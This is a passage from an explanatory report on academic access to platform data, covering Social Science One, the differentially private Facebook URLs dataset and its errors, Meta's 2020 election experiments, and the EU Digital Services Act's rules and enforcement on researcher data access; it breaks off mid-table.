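All these checks need data from outside the interface, which the companies' terms make hard to collect. TikTok's research terms prohibit scraping, and both TikTok and Meta restrict combining their data with other datasets. Bekavac and Mayer acknowledge that their audit may have conflicted with these rules, but they consider independent checks necessary, as do Zheng and colleagues. YouTube lets eligible researchers do some scraping, which suggests that a company can permit independent checks and still decide who does them.

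## Studies run jointly with a platform

Facebook has twice offered academics more access than a research interface provides. In 2018 it promised them data on who saw which links, through a body called Social Science One. In 2020 it worked with academics to run experiments on tens of thousands of users during the US presidential election. No law required either project, so they are the best available tests of what a company will do voluntarily.

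### Social Science One and its missing data

Facebook announced its partnership with Social Science One in April 2018, weeks after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Gary King, a political scientist at Harvard, and Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, designed it to keep the company out of decisions about research. Eight charitable foundations funded it. The Social Science Research Council, a non-profit in New York, organised peer review, and reviewers chose the first grantees without input from Facebook, according to Social Science Space's *SSRC, Social Science One Name Social Media Research Grantees* (2019). Facebook supplied the data but had no right to approve findings. Researchers had to send the company their papers for a privacy check. It requested no changes to Bailey, Gregersen and Roesner's *Interactions with Potential Mis/Disinformation URLs Among U.S. Users on Facebook,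 2017-2019* (2021).

The founders expected the first dataset to be ready in about two months, but it took twenty. King and Persily explain in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research* that Facebook had no systems for sharing data on this scale. Its lawyers also came to believe that the GDPR and the company's privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission might forbid giving researchers data on individuals, even with names removed. King and Persily disagreed with that reading but acknowledged that Facebook, unlike them, had paid a $5 billion fine.

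*Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson* (Nelson, 2019) quotes an August 2019 letter in which the funders said that 83 approved scholars had received only part of the promised data and that some could not complete their projects. The funders gave Facebook until September 30. Facebook released another dataset that month, but not the full one, and the funders declined to extend their support. Social Science One and Facebook described this as the end of a planned one-year term. The Hewlett Foundation, one of the funders, said that technical and legal complexities had kept researchers from getting the breadth of data everyone had hoped for.

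In December 2019, the Social Science One co-chairs and its European advisory committee called the situation "untenable". Facebook finally released the full dataset in February 2020. The foundations' only sanction had been to withdraw the researchers' funding, and Facebook did not need that money.

### What the URLs dataset contained

The Facebook URLs dataset covered 38 million web links that users had shared publicly at least about 100 times between January 2017 and July 2019. For each link and month, it listed the number of people who had viewed, clicked, liked or shared it, broken down by country, age and gender. For American users, it also included an estimate of political leaning based on the pages they followed. The view counts were exposure data, which King and Persily said no internet company had ever given to academics. Researchers worked on Facebook's servers and saw only totals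 for groups.

Facebook first planned to protect users with k-anonymity, which makes each person's record indistinguishable from those of at least k − 1 others. According to a paper that Facebook funded, *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (Kifer, Messing and colleagues, 2020), privacy specialists objected that this guaranteed little. The project then switched to differential privacy, which adds random noise to results to keep anyone from working out whether a particular person's data was included.

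Suppose D and D′ are two versions of a dataset that differ only in one person's records. M is the procedure that turns the data into published numbers, and S is any set of numbers it might publish. M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any result, and δ (delta) allows a small excess over that limit. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, a result that has a 20% chance without your data can have at most a 22.1% chance with it, so an observer who sees that result learns almost nothing about you. Smaller values protect people better but require more noise.

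The URLs dataset used a weaker version of differential privacy, in which the two datasets being compared, D and D′, differ in one action, such as one person viewing one link. Someone with thousands of recorded actions therefore had less protection than someone with ten. Kifer and colleagues call this a compromise, and say Facebook added enough noise to give 99% of users protection close to that of the full version.

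### Why noise hides a rare link but not a large total

Imagine that the company adds noise with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 2,000 to every published count of views. Each count covers one link, in one month, for one group of users. The noise in different counts is independent, so when a researcher adds counts together, much of it cancels. The noise in a sum of 10,000 counts has a standard deviation of

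2,000 × √10,000 = 200,000

while the true total grows 10,000-fold.

| | True views | Range containing 95% of published figures |
|---|---|---|
| One count for a rare link | 500 | −3,420 to 4,420 |
| 10,000 such counts added together | 5 million | 4.6 million to 5.4 million |
| 10,000 counts of 50,000 views each | 500 million | 499.6 million to 500.4 million |

A researcher could not tell whether anyone had seen the rare link, but could measure rare links as a group to within about 8%. The total for popular links is accurate to within 0.1%.

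The real data showed the same pattern. Bailey and colleagues could estimate that Fox News links had between 22.2 and 22.3 billion views. For livebr0adcast.com, a small site where fact-checkers had rated 130 of 156 links false, they could say only that the false links had between 556,000 and 2 million views. This imprecision seriously limits research on disinformation, since a campaign may consist of a few links with modest audiences.

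Facebook left negative counts in the data because raising them to zero would have inflated every total. Researchers also needed special methods for regression. Evans and King (2022), in *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases*, show that ignoring the noise can shrink an estimated effect, exaggerate it or reverse its sign, and they provide corrections that reduce precision somewhat. Some researchers still complained that they did not understand what the noise did to their results, according to the University of Maryland's *Cracking the Privacy Code*.

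The rule of 100 public shares distorted simple descriptions of Facebook more than the noise did. *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data* (Allen, Mobius and colleagues, 2021) compared the dataset with desktop browsing data that the research firm Nielsen collected from a representative panel of Americans. In December 2018, fake-news sites received 2.5% of the panel's clicks from Facebook but 10% of the clicks in the dataset.

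People are more likely to share fake news publicly than, say, a shop's advertisement. Of the links that the panel had clicked, the dataset contained 84% of those to fake news, 50% of those to other news and 23% of the rest. The panel's clicks divided into 2.5%, 24% and 74% among the same three groups, so these rates alone would raise the share of fake news to

(0.84 × 2.5) ÷ (0.84 × 2.5 + 0.50 × 24 + 0.23 × 74) ≈ 7%

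Differences between desktop and phone use might have explained the remaining gap between 7% and 10%, but another explanation emerged a few weeks after the study appeared.

### Half of American users missing

In September 2021 Facebook told researchers that the dataset it had given them omitted about half of its American users, those whose political leaning it could not estimate. *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (Alba, 2021) reported that academics had used the data for two years. Fabio Giglietto, a social media researcher at the University of Urbino in Italy, had found the error by comparing the dataset with figures Facebook had published about its most popular content, according to Feinberg.

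The users missing from the data, who had no political score, saw a good deal of news but shared little of it. According to an erratum to *Cracking Open the News Feed* (Guess, Aslett and colleagues, 2021), the faulty data contained 59.1% of views of news links but 77.3% of shares. When Facebook supplied corrected data, fake news fell from 10% to 7% of clicks, exactly as expected from the 100-share rule. *Addendum to: Research note* (Allen and colleagues, 2022) revises the overstatement from four times to three. Because the error had made Facebook look worse than it was, deliberate manipulation is unlikely.

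In hindsight the unexplained gap was a sign of the error, but outsiders had little chance of recognising it. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues, 2024) points out that the dataset did not include the number of users it covered, so nobody could compare that number with Facebook's known audience. Researchers had no raw logs to count, and they could attribute any mismatch with other sources to the noise, the sharing threshold or the removal of repeated actions.

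Meta's *URL Shares FAQ* discourages comparisons with other datasets because their coverage differs. This is sensible statistical advice, but Giglietto caught the mistake by making such a comparison. The European advisory committee had warned in 2019 that all findings "rest on trust that the platforms have provided complete, accurate data", and had asked for independent auditors.

### Who controlled the 2020 election study

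Facebook's next large collaboration gave academics influence over experiments as well as access to data. Natalie Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led a group of 17 academics, who began working with company researchers in spring 2020. King and Persily had recommended Stroud and Tucker.

Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin, observed the project from June 2020. He attended more than 500 hours of meetings, read emails and drafts, and conducted 41 interviews. His account in Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, lets readers compare each side's powers with those in Social Science One.

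| | Social Science One | 2020 election study |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Academics, within the data Facebook released | Academics, within the experiments Meta allowed |
| Raw data | Facebook only | Meta only |
| What academics worked with | Noisy totals on Facebook's servers | Code, results and live sessions with Meta's researchers |
| Money | Foundations, until the end of 2019 | Meta; the academics took no pay |
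| Publication | Privacy check by Facebook | Meta could object on privacy or legal grounds |

The academics had the final say over research designs, interpretation and wording. They registered their plans in advance, and Meta had no general right to approve papers before publication. But Meta refused to let them invent new features to test, so they could test only changes such as removing ranking or paying people to leave. The Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram* describes the academics' access to data as "no-strings-attached", which is hard to reconcile with Wagner's account.

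### Four experiments on feeds and accounts

Journals published three experiments on feeds in July 2023 and one on account deactivation in 2024. All the participants had consented.

| Change | Participants | Duration | Effects on use of the platform | Political effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | 23,391 on Facebook; 21,373 on Instagram | 3 months | Less time and activity; more political and untrustworthy content; less uncivil content on Facebook | No significant change in polarization or political knowledge |
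| No reshared posts | 23,402 on Facebook | 3 months | Much less political news; less untrustworthy content; fewer clicks and reactions | No significant change in polarization; less knowledge of the news |
| Fewer posts from like-minded sources | 23,377 on Facebook | 3 months | Like-minded sources fell from about 54% to 36% of what people saw | No measurable change in eight attitudes, including polarization |
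| Account deactivated | 19,857 on Facebook; 15,585 on Instagram | 6 weeks before the election | Not applicable | Less political participation, mainly online; no significant change in polarization or turnout |

The deactivation experiment compared people who stayed away for six weeks with people who stayed away for one. Leaving Facebook may have slightly reduced support for Donald Trump, but the result did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set beforehand.

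Some of the findings about behaviour could not have come from public counts. For example, people who saw fewer like-minded posts engaged with fewer of them in total, but with a larger share of those they saw.

The experiments are strong evidence that these particular changes, made for a few weeks or months in late 2020, did not make consenting users much more or less polarized. They are weaker evidence about what years of ranked feeds had already done. Wagner notes that a bitter election campaign is probably the hardest time to reduce polarization. The chronological-feed experiment also tested only switching ranking off, and Gauthier and colleagues' results on X suggest that such a test can miss an effect ranking has already had. Like Twitter's experiment, the 2020 experiments could not show what would happen if the company changed everyone's feed.

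### The emergency changes to the ranked feed

The chronological-feed experiment has drawn the most serious objection. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) compared a chronological feed with Facebook's usual ranked feed from September 24 to December 23, 2020. The share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed, which suggested that ranking protected people from misinformation.

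During those months, however, Meta made 63 emergency changes to the ranked feed to limit false claims of voter fraud. The paper did not report these changes. In a letter published online by Science, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) argue that readers may have mistaken the effect of temporary measures for that of Facebook's normal ranking. Using the URLs dataset, they found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% between election day and early March 2021.

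Guess and colleagues had already cautioned in their paper that results might differ under another ranking system, and they and their critics argued the matter in letters beneath it. The caveat partly answers the criticism. Random assignment still makes the comparison valid for the feeds people actually had, but readers could not learn from a general warning about other systems that the system in the study changed halfway through.

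A rough calculation shows how much of the result might survive. Set the share of untrustworthy content in the chronological feed at 100, which puts the ranked feed at 59.1. If the emergency changes had cut the ranked figure by 24% throughout, the normal feed would have stood at

59.1 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 78

This is still 22% below the chronological feed. The correction could be smaller, because 40 of the experiment's 91 days came before the election. It could also be larger, because a surge of false claims after the vote may have hidden part of the changes' effect. The measures also differ slightly, because Bagchi and colleagues rated news outlets, while the experiment counted posts by accounts with repeated misinformation violations. To close the gap, the emergency changes would have had to reduce untrustworthy content by an average of 41% over the whole experiment.

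So Facebook's normal ranking probably showed people less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed would have, but by less than the paper implies. A similar calculation cannot correct the findings on attitudes. If Meta had set the ranked feed to show less untrustworthy content than usual, the experiment did not test how the normal feed affected people's views.

Bagchi and colleagues note that the company did not have to register changes to its algorithm, although the academics had to register their plans in advance. A company that knew it was being studied could in principle improve its feed while the study ran. They do not show that Meta did this, and fear of unrest after the election is enough to explain the changes. They could estimate the effect of the changes only because they had the URLs dataset, which they say Facebook has not updated since 2022, although it promises updates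 every January and July in the dataset's guide.

### Independence by permission

Wagner concluded that the research was rigorous and trustworthy but should not serve as a model for later collaborations. He called it "independence by permission" because the academics were free only within limits Meta set. In his view, independent research requires some funding from outside the platform, access to raw data, and control over which work comes first.

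Wagner gives an example of those limits in practice. One paper's lead authors asked for data on who was connected to whom, and Meta's researchers said no. After Science had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher remarked that they could have used network data, since another team on the project was doing so. Wagner could not tell whether this was a misunderstanding. Former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. Outsiders who don't know what data a company records will struggle to ask precise questions.

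Meta also guided the order of publication. Its researchers recommended finishing the feed experiments first, and told Wagner that they expected these to show the smallest effects. This made practical sense because experiments are quicker to analyse than studies that combine several kinds of data, but it still meant that the first headlines were favourable to the company. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the papers added to evidence that its platforms alone do not cause harmful polarization. Wagner, several of the academics and officials at Science objected that Meta was overstating the findings. Meta in turn asked Science to add a question mark to its cover line, "Wired to Split", and the journal refused, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

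The argument for such partnerships is that outsiders could not have run most of these experiments alone. Outsiders can pay people to deactivate their accounts, as economists did before the 2018 midterm elections, but they cannot remove reshared posts from thousands of people's feeds or link survey answers to a company's record of what each person saw. Times Higher Education reported that participants thought the project had shown the huge value of access to such data, but warned against copying its terms. Wagner agrees that the academics learned a great deal about how Meta stores and organises data, which helps in writing access rules.

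In *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?*, Munger doubts that better terms would help much. He considers the project the high point of its kind of social science, but argues that platforms change too fast for anyone to repeat the experiments, so precise estimates from 2020 may be of little use for understanding later years. He wants regulators to compel companies to measure and disclose their own effects. The emergency changes support his point about speed. But his remedy would again leave outsiders depending on the company's figures, and the error in the URLs dataset shows why outsiders need to be able to check them.

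No company appears to have allowed as deep a collaboration since. In 2024 Meta and the Center for Open Science, a US non-profit, announced a pilot that would give selected researchers Instagram data for studies of well-being, but the pilot did not include experiments on the feed. CSMaP, which Tucker co-directs, wrote in 2025 that platforms rarely cooperate on such experiments.

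## The EU right to publicly accessible data

Article 40(12) of the DSA requires very large platforms, including those run by Meta, TikTok and X, to give researchers access to data that are already public. The European Commission can fine these companies if the access is inadequate. The companies and researchers disagree about what several parts of the provision require.

### What Article 40(12) requires

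The duty applies only to services that the Commission has designated because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population. Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act* that nearly half of the companies on the list are not American. The list includes the shopping sites AliExpress, Temu and Zalando as well as social networks. In August 2026 the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT. Newly designated services have four months to comply, so Reddit, which limited its API in 2023, should come under the duty in December. Amazon and Zalando challenged their designations in the EU's General Court, lost, and have appealed. If either wins, researchers will lose this right to its data.

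Article 40(12) is open to researchers without a university post and expressly includes those at non-profit bodies, so an election-monitoring group can qualify. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work, be able to keep the data secure and protect personal information, and ask only for data that are necessary and proportionate to the project. Only those who want non-public data must also belong to a research institution and commit to publishing their results free of charge.

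Journalists are in a weaker position. Democracy Reporting International found that companies' application forms do not exclude them outright but require a timeline, funding sources and a detailed method, which a reporter following a lead may not have. Telegram and Bluesky, by contrast, let anyone with a user account use their APIs.

Researchers may use the data only to study systemic risks in the EU. Article 34 of the DSA lists these risks, which include the spread of illegal content and negative effects on fundamental rights, elections, public security, minors and health. A study of how often French teenagers see dieting videos would qualify, but a study of American voters probably would not. Seiling, Iglesias Keller and colleagues (2025), in *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*, point out that the law does not restrict where researchers live, so a team in Brazil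 can apply to study a German election. However, some researchers report that platforms rejected them for living outside the EU.

For non-public data, the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency also lists the purpose of testing whether a platform's measures against these risks work. It does not list this purpose for public data, so a researcher who wants public data to test a warning label may have to present the project as a study of the risk itself.

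The DSA requires platforms to give access "without undue delay" and, where technically possible, to supply data in real time, but it sets no deadline. Democracy Reporting International found that most stated review times fell between three and six weeks. LinkedIn's audit report counts data as on time if they arrive within 45 working days (nine weeks) after everyone has signed the agreements, and reaching those agreements takes additional time. X publishes no timetable, and in Democracy Reporting International's experience its review can take more than eight months, by which time an election that a researcher wanted to monitor may be over.

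### Applying to the company

Researchers apply separately to each company, which decides whether they meet the legal conditions. Seiling and colleagues counted 8 questions on Snap's form and 55 on Meta's, which also required a phone number and date of birth. Some applicants described long exchanges in which a platform repeatedly made them narrow their purpose and the data they wanted.

Platforms decide whether to grant access, even when a study might embarrass them. In 2022 several large platforms signed a voluntary code on disinformation that included plans for an independent body to help vet researchers. All the very large platforms that had signed withdrew from that commitment in January 2025. A rejected applicant can complain to a national coordinator or to the Commission. The Commission does not give opinions on individual cases, but it uses complaints to decide whether a platform is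 systematically breaking the law.

There are few figures on how many applicants succeed. Platforms used to publish them under the same code, but Democracy Reporting International wrote in December 2025 that the platforms it reviewed had stopped. According to Bruns's notes on a talk in March 2026, platforms now report requests and approvals to the EU. Both accounts can be right if the platforms give regulators figures they do not publish.

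The DSA 40 Data Access Collaboratory, a project at the Weizenbaum Institute, runs an independent tracker where researchers report what happened to their applications. About three quarters of the reported applications to X were rejected, while about three quarters of those to TikTok were approved. These results may not be typical, because researchers choose whether to report. The Commission's decision gives X's acceptance rate for May 2024 as 4.7%, and the rate has probably risen since then. If it hadn't, accepted researchers would have to be almost seven times as likely as rejected ones to use the tracker for it to show a quarter accepted, and rejected researchers probably have more reason to report. The size of the rise is uncertain, since a small number of reports can give a misleading rate.

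The difference in approval rates between X and TikTok is harder to explain by who chose to report, because that bias would presumably affect both platforms. But approval rates exclude people who gave up on the application form, and researchers approved by TikTok have still received incomplete data.

### What counts as publicly accessible

Article 40(12) covers data that are "publicly accessible in their online interface", a phrase the DSA does not define. It must include some material that only logged-in users can see, or it would cover very little of a service such as Instagram.

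Recital 98, part of the explanatory text at the start of the DSA, gives examples of publicly accessible data, such as total impressions, reactions, shares and comments for content from public pages, public groups and public figures. A company that leaves out accounts with few followers, as Meta has done, can argue that their owners are not public figures. However, these are only examples, and Article 40(12) makes access depend on what the interface shows, not on how well known the author is. The ordinary meaning of the words favours including posts from any profile that a stranger can open and read.

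Stories raise a different problem because they disappear after 24 hours. A company could argue that a story is no longer publicly accessible by the time a researcher searches for it. The argument is weak where real-time access is technically possible, since a service that can show a story to its users within seconds should usually be able to send it to a research interface before it expires.

The dispute over metadata is partly about whether the "interface" is what appears on the screen or everything the service sends to it. Some of the data researchers don't receive would be part of the interface under either definition. For example, all the major platforms say they label AI-generated content, but of the very large platforms that Democracy Reporting International reviewed, only YouTube supplies those labels to researchers. The organisation worked from the companies' documentation, so it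 could not check how reliable YouTube's labels are.

Seiling and colleagues suggest one way to settle such disputes. Outsiders can obtain some data, such as media files, content labels and signs that a platform has restricted a post's visibility, without using the research interface. A researcher could request these data through the procedure for non-public data and show in the application that they are publicly accessible. Regulators could then require the platform to supply them under Article 40(12). Guidance from the Commission would be quicker, and both Seiling and colleagues and Democracy Reporting International have recommended it.

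Researchers also object to the companies' deletion rules for public data. LinkedIn, for example, requires researchers to delete data within ten days if the company asks. The delegated act, which sets the procedure for requesting non-public data, forbids platforms from imposing deletion or storage rules on that data that may hinder the research. Researchers can therefore have firmer protection against deletion demands for non-public data than for public posts.

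Democracy Reporting International argues that the same protection should apply to both public and non-public data. The comparison is persuasive but not decisive, because a national coordinator examines the safeguards before approving access to non-public data, while only the company examines them for public data. The organisation also objects to Meta's and TikTok's locked-down environments, citing a 2022 report by a European Digital Media Observatory working group that recommended reserving such environments for high-risk data and letting researchers export less sensitive data through APIs.

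### The fine on X

To enforce Article 40(12), the Commission can open formal proceedings against a company and publish preliminary findings, to which the company may reply. It can then fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover or accept binding commitments that end the case without a fine.

X was the first company to be fined. The Commission opened proceedings in December 2023, published preliminary findings in July 2024 and fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025. Bellissens (2026) describes three breaches in *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. X sold blue checkmarks that misled users about which accounts it had verified, kept an inadequate advertising archive and failed to give researchers proper access to public data. The Commission based the fine on the gravity, duration and impact of the breaches.

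On researcher access, the Commission objected to the obstacles in X's application process and to terms of service that stopped researchers from collecting public data independently, including by scraping. If the Commission is right about the terms, a platform that offers a good API can still break the law by forbidding eligible researchers to scrape.

The wording of Article 40(12) would let X argue that a duty to "give access" leaves the company free to choose the method. Recital 98 supports the Commission's position, however, because it says platforms should not prevent qualifying researchers from using publicly accessible data. Democracy Reporting International notes that the Commission had taken the same position earlier in 2025, when it accepted binding commitments from AliExpress. At the end of 2025, LinkedIn still banned all automated collection, while Meta, TikTok and YouTube allowed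 it only with their approval.

X had 90 working days to submit a plan to remedy the breaches concerning advertising and researchers. In its opinion of 15 June 2026, the European Board for Digital Services, made up of the national coordinators, found the proposed changes partly adequate but the audit measures, and therefore the whole plan, insufficient. The Commission accepted the plan on 16 July after clarifying several points, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X must provide free access and faster decisions, and its terms must no longer prohibit eligible researchers from scraping public data. Its deadline is mid-January 2027, more than three years after the proceedings began.

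This promise may still lead to disputes, because the Commission's announcement does not specify whether researchers can scrape once they meet the DSA's conditions or need X's approval first. A company can also remove a ban from its terms and still block automated traffic. An independent auditor will assess the changes, and X must carry out any recommendations. This audit, about which the Board has doubts, is the main safeguard against the plan failing in practice.

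X has also challenged the decision in the EU's General Court. The challenge does not suspend X's obligations unless the court orders a suspension, but a ruling could uphold or reject the Commission's position on scraping.

### The cases against Meta and TikTok

On 24 October 2025 the Commission published preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok were also breaching Article 40(12). SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) reports the Commission's complaint that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok may have introduced burdensome procedures and tools for requesting public data, which often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. These findings do not settle whether the companies broke the law, but they are consistent with the gaps that independent audits have measured.

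| Company | Proceedings opened | Action on public data | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | December 2023 | Preliminary findings in July 2024; fine in December 2025 | Must carry out its plan by mid-January 2027 |
| TikTok | February 2024 | Preliminary findings in October 2025 | Investigation continuing in December 2025 |
| AliExpress | March 2024 | Binding commitments in June 2025 | Commitments in force |
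| Meta | April 2024 | Preliminary findings in October 2025 | Unresolved in November 2026 |

Meta denied any breach. A spokesperson said the company had already changed its data access tools and was still negotiating with the Commission, according to a statement reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta and TikTok found in breach of Digital Services Act*. The following month, Meta lowered the follower threshold for personal Instagram accounts to 100, which partly addressed the criticism about missing posts.

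On 30 November 2026 the Commission made commitments from Meta legally binding, but they address the October 2025 findings on reporting illegal content and appealing moderation decisions. Meta promised to let users report illegal content within two clicks instead of 11 to 20, and to let them explain and document their appeals. The Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* mentions no commitment on researcher access, and Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting* that the findings on researcher access remain unresolved.

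It is not certain what remains open. On the same day, the Commission adopted two decisions closing other parts of the Meta proceedings because the conditions for continuing were not met. EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026) does not identify those parts. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) lists several matters still under investigation, including the availability of a tool for outsiders to monitor elections in real time, but not the broader finding on researcher access. That list may be incomplete, so Stanciuc's explicit statement is better evidence than the omission. In any case, Meta made no binding commitment on researcher access in that settlement.

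In December 2025 the Commission accepted TikTok's commitments on advertising transparency, settling that part of its case. The announcement, reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*, lists data access for researchers among the matters still under investigation.

In reply to the October findings, TikTok argued that loosening its safeguards would put the DSA in direct tension with the GDPR, and asked regulators to explain how companies should reconcile the two. The problem is real, because public posts often contain personal data, and a company that hands them over in bulk may worry about liability for what happens to the data afterwards. Privacy could justify security checks on researchers, and perhaps limits on exporting data about private individuals. But it does not explain why TikTok's interface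 failed to return popular videos by the company's own chief executive and by a national newspaper, or why a platform would reject qualified researchers because of where they live. The DSA already addresses part of the problem by requiring applicants to show that they can protect personal data and need the data they request.

### Suing for access in Berlin

Because the Commission does not decide individual complaints, a researcher with an urgent project may have to go to court. Democracy Reporting International has taken X to court in Berlin twice.

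The first case concerned the German election of February 2025. That month the Berlin Regional Court issued an interim order requiring X to give Democracy Reporting International access to public data about the campaign until shortly after the vote. X objected, and in May the court ruled against the organisation because the case had not met the urgency requirement for such an order. But the court accepted that German courts could hear these claims, which is useful for researchers in Germany, who would otherwise have to sue in Ireland, where X has its EU headquarters.

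The second case led to the appeals court's order of February 2026 on the Hungarian election, two months before the April vote. The order covered the campaign and the election's aftermath. By contrast, the Commission took almost two years to impose a fine on X after opening proceedings against it.

It is not yet settled across the EU whether researchers can enforce the DSA this way. Peers wrote in 2026 that case law had not clarified whether private parties can sue very large platforms for breaking the DSA while the Commission also enforces it. The Berlin orders support researchers who want to sue, but courts in other countries do not have to follow them, and the EU's Court of Justice could disagree. Interim orders also help only the applicant and the project before the court, so another group that X turns away would have to bring its own case and show that it, too, cannot wait.

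## The EU route to non-public data

Researchers who want non-public data, such as records of what each user saw, apply to a public authority instead of the platform. If the authority approves a project, it sends the platform a formal demand for specified data, called a reasoned request, and the applicants become vetted researchers for that project only. Article 40(4) to (11) and the delegated act set out the procedure.

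Each EU country has a national coordinator, the authority that supervises the DSA there. The coordinator in the country where a platform has its EU headquarters makes the final decision on requests for that platform's data. Most very large platforms have their EU headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, decides most applications.

### What researchers can request

The delegated act, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (European Commission, 2025), gives examples of data that researchers can request. The last column of the table adds a question each kind of data could help answer.

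| Kind of data | Examples in the delegated act | A question it could help answer |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Profiles, networks of contacts, each person's exposure and engagement histories | Did the same teenagers see all ten dieting videos? |
| Recommendations | Data used to personalise them | Why did a user receive a post from a stranger? |
| Advertising | Targeting, profiling, cost per click | Which groups did a campaign pay to reach? |
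| Tests | Results of A/B tests of new features | Did a change to the feed spread more false claims? |
| Moderation | Archives of moderated posts and accounts, data on moderation systems, changelogs | Did the removed posts break the rules? |
| Shopping | Prices, quantities and characteristics of goods | How many unsafe toys did a site sell? |

The category "data related to content recommendations" is broad enough to cover the predicted reactions and scores that determine the order of a feed, although the list does not name them. The items on the list are only examples. According to Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA*, researchers may request any type of data if they meet the legal conditions.

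The Digital Services Act gives researchers access to non-public data only for research on systemic risks. *Seeing in the dark* (Botero Arcila, Ramaciotti and Cabale, 2026) notes that this excludes useful work such as detecting epidemics early from social media posts. The law also excludes small platforms, where extremist groups often thrive.

### One application, step by step

Suppose a team at a university in Lyon wants to study a video app that has its EU headquarters in Dublin. The team wants to know how often the app shows extreme dieting videos to French girls aged 13 to 17 who never searched for them, and whether the company's limit on such videos has worked. To find out, the team needs exposure data from a sample of accounts, the company's own labels for dieting videos and the results of any A/B test of the limit.

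A research team starts with the platform's data catalogue. Every very large platform must publish one that describes data that researchers can request, how the data are structured and how the company suggests giving access. The catalogue does not have to be exhaustive, and researchers may request data that it omits.

The team also has to consider whether public data would be enough, as Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* tells all applicants to do. Researchers can still request data that are available elsewhere if they give a good reason, such as evidence that the other source is unreliable. TikTok's API, for example, has proved unreliable.

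The team then applies through an online portal run by the Commission. Each application covers both vetted status and access to the data, but for only one platform, so comparing two platforms takes two applications. The team should name everyone who will use the data, because neither the DSA nor the delegated act provides a way to add people later.

Article 40(8) sets seven conditions.

| Condition | What the Lyon team would supply |
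|---|---|
| Affiliation with a research organisation | Employment contracts or similar proof for every member |
| Independence from commercial interests | A declaration from every member |
| Disclosure of funding | Each funder, the amount and the duration, including grants still under review |
| Security, confidentiality and protection of personal data | The risks it has identified, its safeguards and proof that the university can provide them |
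| Necessity and proportionality | Reasons for the data requested and the period they cover |
| A purpose connected with systemic risk | An explanation of how the videos may endanger minors' health |
| Free publication | A commitment to publish within a reasonable time after the research ends |

The Irish regulator says the term "research organisation" may include civil-society groups that conduct scientific research mainly to support a public-interest mission. It also says applicants must show that they are independent, not just disclose a commercial interest.

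Proportionality affects basic choices in the study's design. Suppose that 10% of the girls saw more than 50 dieting videos in six months. With a random sample of n accounts, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ n)

or 1.3 percentage points for 2,000 accounts and 0.4 points for 20,000. If the team only needs to know whether the share is closer to 5% or 10%, it would struggle to justify collecting the viewing histories of another 18,000 children. It might justify the larger sample if it wanted to study a small group, such as girls who had reported dieting videos to the company.

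Exposure histories are personal data, so the team must also identify a legal basis under the GDPR, such as a task in the public interest, and show that it has assessed the risks to the people in the data. The GDPR requires a formal impact assessment when the processing is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights, as a study of teenagers' viewing histories probably would. The Irish regulator encourages applicants to consult their organisation's data protection officer in advance.

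The team can apply to the French coordinator or directly to the Irish one. The Irish coordinator expects many applications, so it encourages EU researchers to apply through the coordinator in their own country. The French coordinator would make an initial assessment and forward the file, but the Irish coordinator would decide. The Irish coordinator accepts documents only in English or Irish, so the team would have to translate its French contracts.

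The Irish regulator has 80 working days from the filing date to issue a reasoned request or explain why it will not. It can take longer if it gives the team its reasons and a new date, and the delegated act sets no limit on the delay. The regulator may consult independent experts. The Irish statute, available as the Law Reform Commission's *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009), also lets the regulator demand more information from applicants before it decides.

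If the regulator approves, it states in its reasoned request when access begins and ends and how the researchers will get the data, for example as files or only in a secure environment. It also publishes an overview on the portal with the topic, platform, data requested and terms of access.

The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, according to Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, a law firm's copy of the provision. The platform can argue that it does not have access to the data, or that sharing them would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also propose an alternative. Under the delegated act, commercial interests do not automatically justify refusal, but they can lead to stricter terms of access.

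The first of these arguments could defeat many requests for exposure data. If the video app deletes its logs after 30 days, the records the Lyon team wants may be gone before the request arrives. The regulator has to check whether the company has properly supported its claim and whether the lack of access is permanent, but it cannot restore deleted data.

If the regulator rejects the platform's proposed changes, the platform can ask for mediation. The last column of the table shows how long the team might have waited by the end of each step, leaving out public holidays and extensions.

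| Step | Time allowed | Weeks since the team applied |
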